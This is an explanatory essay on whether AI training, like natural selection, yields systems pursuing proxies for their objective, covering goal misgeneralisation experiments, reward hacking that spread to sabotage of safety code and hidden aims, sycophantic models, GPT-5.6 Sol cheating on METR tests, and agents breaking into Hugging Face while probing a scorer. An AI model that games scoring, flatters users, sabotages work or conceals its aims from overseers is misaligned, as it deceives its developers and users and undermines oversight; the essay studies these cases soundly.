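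The commenter suggests other reasons why selection didn't produce this aim. Working out how today's choices affect the number of one's grandchildren takes time, and may have been too difficult for our ancestors. Selection tends to adapt existing mechanisms, even when starting over would work better. And genes affect thoughts only through a long and complicated process of development. This last obstacle is smaller in AI training, but the others could affect it too, so the commenter expects RLHF to produce a collection of unreliable proxies, perhaps slightly better than people's.

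The essay replies that the concept alone was never meant to be enough. People would also have had to plan around it, carry out those plans and do better than their rivals as a result, and genes would have had to affect how strongly they tended to do all this. Perhaps ancestors who thought about grandchildren planned badly. The essay concedes that the human record is then consistent with the theory but doesn't favour it over the alternatives.

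In Byrnes's account of the brain, genes can attach a motive to a learned concept if some inborn circuit responds at roughly the right moments for an assessor to learn to predict the response. A baby's face or cry could trigger such a circuit. But a grandchild looks and sounds much like any other child of the same age, and no inborn circuit could detect the difference between four grandchildren and seven. This would explain why grandparents often love the grandchildren they hold but rarely try to have as many as possible.

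Gradient descent doesn't need an inborn trigger, because it works on a single network and traces each error back to the connections that contributed to it, wherever in the network the concept is. The example of grandchildren therefore shows that the adjusting process must be able to reach a concept, and in a language model it usually can. This considerably weakens the argument from evolution, because it removes one of the main reasons selection had to rely on proxies.

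It doesn't show that training will select the right concept. Another commenter points out that in ordinary conversations, kindness overlaps with many other ideas, such as "the user will rate this text as kind", and some of these may be simpler. The author answers that corrigibility might be more forgiving, because a system with a slightly wrong idea of it would still hesitate to seize resources or rewrite itself, which would keep its mistake small. The commenter doubts that the safe range of mistakes is large enough. Neither proposes an experiment to settle the question.

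People today have the concept of fitness, and Benson-Tilsen points out in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that they often knowingly choose not to maximise it. But the concept is so recent that selection has had only two or three generations to favour people who care about it. Their choices are therefore limited evidence, because they don't show what would have happened if selection had been able to favour people for wanting fitness.

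Suppose selection acted on whole adult brains that already held every concept, including fitness, instead of on genomes that have to grow a brain from scratch. Someone copies the brains with small random changes and keeps copying those that leave the most descendants. A brain whose wish for descendants grew slightly stronger would have an immediate advantage, so the wish could spread as it never could among our ancestors. But a brain that wanted only to compose music, and that understood the copying rule, would also try to have many descendants so that later brains like it could go on composing. As long as the rule stayed in force, selection would hardly favor either brain over the other.

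Language models can have the musician's kind of knowledge because their training text describes how companies train language models. Our ancestors never behaved well in order to be favored by natural selection, but a system that knows about its own training could do something similar, either by aiming at the reward itself or by hiding another goal until training ends. Having more concepts therefore makes the intended goal easier for training to reach, but it also makes these two failures possible, and neither has a real counterpart in evolution.

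### Whether genes have kept brains useful to them

One can also read the evolutionary record as a success. For more than 500 million years, animals with brains have mostly fed, hidden, mated and cared for their young in ways that spread their genes, even though genes, unlike brains, cannot see, plan or learn within a lifetime. Perhaps people could keep an AI system useful to them in the same way, even if it were cleverer than they are.

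In a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, creatures lived in a world with food, obstacles and carnivores. Each had one network that chose its movements and could learn, and another that rated how well things were going. Simulated genes fixed the second network for life, and the world provided no rewards. A creature whose second network rated carnivores as good would learn to run towards them and soon die. In the first generations, nearly all the ratings were poor. Over many generations, selection produced ratings that taught the creatures to find food and avoid danger.

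Evolution's record of producing rewards that work looks better than it should, because the animals we see descend only from those whose rewards worked. Vast numbers of others died with rewards that didn't. Selection solves easy and hard problems alike by trial and error, so these deaths don't show that good rewards are hard to design. They do show that selection could continue after any number of failures, whereas people may not be able to recover from even one with a very powerful AI system.

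A more serious problem is that most animals had no way to satisfy their desires without also doing what spread their genes. A gazelle cannot invent contraception, so its desire for sex leads to young whether or not it wants any. Rough proxies were enough to spread genes because animals had so few options. Humans were the first to have many more, and the fall in birth rates over the last two centuries is the result. If AI systems acquire more options than their developers have, humans are a better comparison for them than gazelles.

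Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that AI systems have no drives of the animal kind. He calls an animal's inborn preferences "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has rejected a bad option before natural selection could do so by killing the animal. The taste stands in for selection, and so is a proxy for it. Evolution corrected the mistakes of early selectors by adding others, from the membrane that keeps poisons out of a cell to the human ability to imagine a thorn before stepping on it.

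According to Heylighen, these preferences all serve a living body that has to keep rebuilding itself or die. An AI system has no such body, and if its electricity fails it simply stops. People select AI systems for their usefulness, so the systems acquire preferences from users and from text but no drive of their own to survive or dominate. He thinks this selection instead pushes them towards slavishly pleasing the user. He also says that language models absorb human morality along with human knowledge. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly answer with something like "wrong", because that is how people usually continue it.

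Heylighen's argument is good evidence against one careless version of the comparison, in which AI systems inherit an ape's hunger for rank just because they are intelligent. But selection for usefulness could still produce a system that wants something that merely accompanied usefulness, and a wish to please users may turn out to be an example. Training could also reward a habit of acquiring resources, for the reasons Ngo and colleagues give, without any struggle for survival. Heylighen himself mentions that a system trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss.

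His point about text is also weaker than his example suggests. Human writing includes murderers' confessions, propaganda and novels about fraud, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too. Training on text teaches it both what people consider wrong and how wrongdoers think and speak. Which of these guides its behaviour depends on its later training and its situation.

### How each difference affects the argument

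The table lists the main differences between AI training and natural selection. Its last column shows how each difference affects the middle conclusion of the argument from evolution, that a trained system will probably want something other than its training objective.

| Difference | Natural selection | Training an AI system | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome, which then grows a brain | The network's own connections | Weakens it, because training can act directly on a concept in the network |
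| Feedback | A number of offspring for each life | A correction for every word, and later a score for an answer or task | Weakens it, but less for long tasks with a single score |
| Available concepts | No concept of fitness, and no inborn way to detect grandchildren | Helpfulness, honesty and the system's own training | Could go either way, because the intended goal and reward-seeking both become easier to learn |
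| Who sets the rewards | Nobody | Developers, who can inspect behaviour and change the rewards or data | Weakens it where they can recognise a mistake |
| Learning within a lifetime | Vast, unsupervised and mostly lost at death | Mostly complete before use in current language models | Weakens it, unless systems go on learning unsupervised |
| New surroundings | New individuals grow up in them and learn from them | The same trained network has to deal with them | Could go either way, because the human record is a looser match but a fixed network can't adapt by further learning |
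| Variety of rewards | Many inborn signals, refined over millions of years | Fewer signals, revised over months or years | Strengthens it, because each signal has had less testing |
| What gets selected | Bodies that survive and reproduce | Behaviour that users and developers find useful | Makes animal-like drives less likely, but has little effect on the case for proxies |
| Cost of failure | Selection continues after any number of deaths | A single failure could be irreversible if the system is powerful enough | No effect on whether a mismatch occurs, but makes one more dangerous |

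## What trained systems have been found to pursue

Researchers can look for proxies in trained systems directly, rather than inferring them from animals. They separate a likely proxy from the training objective, as the sweet pellet with no energy in it separates sweetness from energy, and see which one the system pursues. They also know exactly which behaviour earned reward in the past.

### The coin at the end of the level

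The best-known result comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the training objective.

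An agent that always runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a network with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean the trained network died or got stuck less often. In one level, the trained network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A network trained by a different method went back for the coin.

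More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the network did much better when only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the network learned to find coins anywhere. But some proxies were harder to remove. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' network still relied on the corner when they scattered the cheese around it, and stopped only when the cheese could be quite far away.

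Another of their games produced something like hoarding. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because successes with keys came more often than successes with chests.

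Even in CoinRun, it is hard to say what the network was pursuing. One part of it chooses moves and another estimates future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. If its goal had been the wall, it should have stayed there, but in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it kept moving right. The two parts of this small network had apparently learned different proxies for the coin.

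### Predicting a goal from its training

These experiments show that a network can learn the wrong goal, but we can't use them to predict which goal it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from the agent's training history.

Brown and Young trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every step that didn't reach it. Each game lasted at most 200 steps. The goal was a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring in red, blue or black, which makes twelve possible objects. Brown and Young trained twelve agents for 3 million steps, each on a different object. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red and black objects, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. They gave another 190 agents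 training that included distractors, which were objects that earned no points.

Brown and Young tested what the agents had learned to pursue by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one they reached first. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes.

Training had not rewarded the agents for any particular choice between most of these objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

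P(the agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*score of A* − *score of B*))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Scores like these can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young worked out scores from three-quarters of the data and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even about objects they had never encountered in training.

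The preferences depended on the colours and shapes of the training goals. Shape generally mattered more than colour, with crosses having the most influence and black the least. Agents usually still placed some value on what they had learned to value in the first stage after completing the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone.

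Brown and Young built a simple model of this process, drawing partly on theories of animal learning. The model gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is roughly the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its colour and shape until the goal's total value reaches a fixed level.

Suppose this level is 4, every feature has a value of 0 at the start, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red crosses raises red to 2 and cross to 2. If the agent then trains on red rings, a red ring is already worth 2 because it is red, so training adds only 2 more, raising red to 3 and ring to 1. A red ring is now worth 4 but a red cross is worth 5, so the agent prefers the goal from its first stage to the one it has just trained on. An agent trained only on red rings would have valued ring at 2.

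In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives they tried, including one based only on the last goal. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has a real effect but explains little of the variation.

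Premise 4 of the argument from evolution was that a trained system will probably want things that correlated with its training objective. These agents did, and their training history largely predicted which things they wanted. But Brown and Young used one kind of small network, one training method and one type of maze, and trained each agent only once. Even the finding about shape and colour may not hold elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that case.

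### Cheating that spread

Language models are also trained in several stages, but they can do far more than move around a maze. They learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave the model information about ways to cheat, then used reward to train it on real tasks where cheating was possible. At about the same time as it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. For example, when they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people who had harmful aims,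 and its reasoning sometimes included plans to hide its own aims from its developers.

The cheating alone would show only that the scoring was faulty. The sabotage is more interesting because it earned no reward and, unlike the earlier proxies, had not accompanied reward in training. Sweetness accompanied energy, and the end of the level accompanied the coin. The model seems to have generalised from cheating to bad character more broadly, perhaps because human writing associates the two.

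Another result supports this explanation. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. It earned reward for the same behaviour in both cases, so what it learned depended on how it understood that behaviour. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some longer tasks.

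The researchers chose tasks on which cheating was possible and told the model how to cheat, so the 12% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary training has this effect.

### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

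In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues also found that a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to accept responsibility and repair a conflict. Yet people trust and prefer models that support their views, according to Fortune (2026), so companies have an incentive to keep their models flattering.

That preference makes it difficult to say what a flattering model is pursuing. If raters reward flattery as users do, a model might acquire a narrow habit of praising people. It might instead aim at approval, or try to be helpful but have a mistaken idea of what helps. All three models would give similar answers to the person in the park. But if a user sincerely asked for harsh criticism and rated the answer by how many faults it found, a model that aimed at approval should become harsh, while one with a habit of praise should tend to keep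 praising.

### Agents that studied their scorer

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that it could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

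METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400 hours. OpenAI also acknowledges, in documentation quoted by R&D World, that the model sometimes cheated and made up research results.

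The reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows that training left it with some tendency to get results in ways that its instructions ruled out. METR believes that a task's instructions and exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the rate isn't a fixed property of the model, and a report of cheating doesn't show that the model always pursues a high score.

A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said the agents did it to steal the test's answers. After an investigation, METR (2026) concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents continued after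 finding the answers. They were guarding against a check that might expose their cheating, but iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that the check did not exist.

Much of the agents' behaviour is consistent with wanting only a high score, but METR also says that some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk, to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this, unless it expected the others' discoveries to help it later.

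The investigation also had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents to go through more than 70,000 messages and files. One of those agents had taken part in the attack. Cotra said the investigators did not think it had deceived them, but they could not confirm this.

### Which motives training can leave in place

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the behavioural selection model in December 2025. In this model, a system's motives compete for control of its behaviour. A motive gains influence when the actions it produces earn reward, and loses influence when they don't. Several quite different motives can therefore survive if they lead to equally rewarded actions.

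Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, January 2026) summarises the main possibilities. A system could be a fitness-seeker, which wants its behaviour to be reinforced or selected. It could seek a high score only as a means to a further goal, which Mallen calls scheming. Or it could have what he calls a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

Training can also preserve the intended goal if pursuing it scores about as well as pursuing the others. Developers can make this more likely by fixing faults in the scoring, so that honest work scores as well as cheating. They can also tell the system during training that an exploit is acceptable, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did, so that it can use the exploit and get the reward while still following instructions.

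The animals in this report mostly have kludges, such as a squirrel's separate urges to bury nuts, to eat and to run from foxes. The musician in the last section was a schemer, who had many descendants so that later brains could go on composing.

Reward-seekers are the best-known fitness-seekers, but Mallen thinks others are about as plausible. Some might care only about the rewards that reinforce their current action. In many forms of training, the total that reinforces an action at time *t* is

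*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps later counts as 5.9. A system that cared only about this total for its current action would have less reason to sacrifice anything for its later actions, so Mallen thinks it might be less likely to seize power. Others might want to be the version that the company puts to work, even if they had to give up reward to achieve that.

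He suggests telling these motives apart with what he calls an honest test. Developers give a system complete control of its own training in an isolated environment and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A reward-seeker should give itself the highest possible reward, even if it knows that its developers will then refuse to use it. A system that wants to be used should behave well. The test works only if the system believes its developers, which it may not.

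Mallen is more worried about what developers do after they find a problem. If they keep training against visible reward-seeking, they may produce a system that has stopped seeking reward, or one that has learned to avoid being noticed. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was obvious enough to detect, and says it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less.

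### Is aiming at the score simpler?

Mallen's case for fitness-seekers depends partly on simplicity. A single aim, such as getting a high score, applies to every task, so training can strengthen it on all of them, while a narrow habit gets stronger only when its own kind of task comes up.

Training could make a system much more likely to reason about its score if what it learns on one kind of task carries over to others. Suppose a system starts out reasoning about its score once for every 1,000 times it relies on habit, and that reasoning about the score works better, so each round of training raises those odds by 1%. It trains on ten kinds of task, with 100 rounds of each. If nothing it learns carries over between kinds, the odds on each kind rise only to about 2.7 to 1,000. If everything carries over, each kind benefits from all 1,000 rounds, and the odds rise to about 21 to 1 in favour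 of reasoning about the score.

In CoinRun, variety in training favoured the intended goal because the coin was no longer always at the end of the level. But a high score brings reward however varied the tasks are, so if every task has some fault in its scoring, more tasks may strengthen a motive to look for faults.

It isn't obvious, however, that aiming at the score is simpler than a mixture of narrower motives. A system that aims for a high score on a programming task still has to be able to program, and the aim doesn't supply that ability. If the aim adds only a rule such as "do well on tests", it replaces very little, and the system could learn that rule without the further aim. Aiming at the score would have a clear advantage only if reasoning about the scorer led the system to better actions than its habits did, as it might on tasks with many faults to exploit. If habit worked just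 as well, the odds in the calculation would not rise at all.

Mallen accepts that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. He also expects real systems to have mixed motives, such as a strong wish for reward and a weak wish for something else. The weaker wish could have more influence, for better or worse, when a system believes nobody is training or testing it.

### A squirrel that knew about selection

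Unlike a squirrel, which can't work out what natural selection favours and act on it, the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on their ideas about how their scorer worked. They were trying to defeat a check that did not exist, so rewards or penalties from that check could not have taught them to do this. Training may have given them a general concern with scoring, but they had to imagine the check themselves.

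Such a system can exploit a fault in the scoring as soon as it finds one. Selection took many generations to make black snakes wary of toads, but a system that learns how its scorer works can change its behaviour within a single task. It can also stop following a proxy that no longer leads to reward. A CoinRun agent that knew its reward came from the coin, and wanted that reward, would have turned back for the coin.

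Experiments on trained systems are harder to interpret when the systems can tell that they are being tested. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels did not know what he was testing, so he could take their behaviour at face value. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety, say that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A system that pursues a high score and believes that it is being scored may behave just like one with the intended goal. Changing the tasks will reveal the difference only if it also changes what the system believes about the scoring.

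A version of the devaluation test might show whether a model cheats for the sake of the score or from habit. Researchers could tell the model, truthfully and convincingly, that nobody will score a task and that the result won't affect its training. A model that cheats for the score should then stop, while one that cheats from habit should continue. But a model that stopped might have taken the message as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, and one that continued might not have believed it. The test on rats doesn't depend on the animal believing a message, because researchers can devalue the pellets by letting the rat eat its fill.

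### What the behaviour leaves open

Several goals can fit the same behaviour even in a maze, where researchers control everything. Langosco and colleagues could not tell whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the right, for the wall or for the end of the level until they let it pass through the wall. Many more goals could explain a language model's behaviour, and researchers can rarely make such a clean change to test them. The attack on Hugging Face looked at first like an attempt to steal answers and later like an attempt to understand a scorer, and the agents may have had different motives.

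Reading a model's written reasoning can help show what it is pursuing. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 records that included such reasoning. METR thinks OpenAI was right not to train its models on this reasoning, since doing so could teach them to hide their intentions. But a model that writes that it needs to satisfy the scorer may want a high score, think its developers want one, or be repeating a pattern that earned reward before.

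The results also depend heavily on training. A few randomly placed coins, an earlier stage with a different goal, or a sentence saying that cheating is acceptable can change what a system does. These cases therefore don't show how often trained systems in general will acquire the wrong goal. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out what motives were behind them and how training and use produced those motives.
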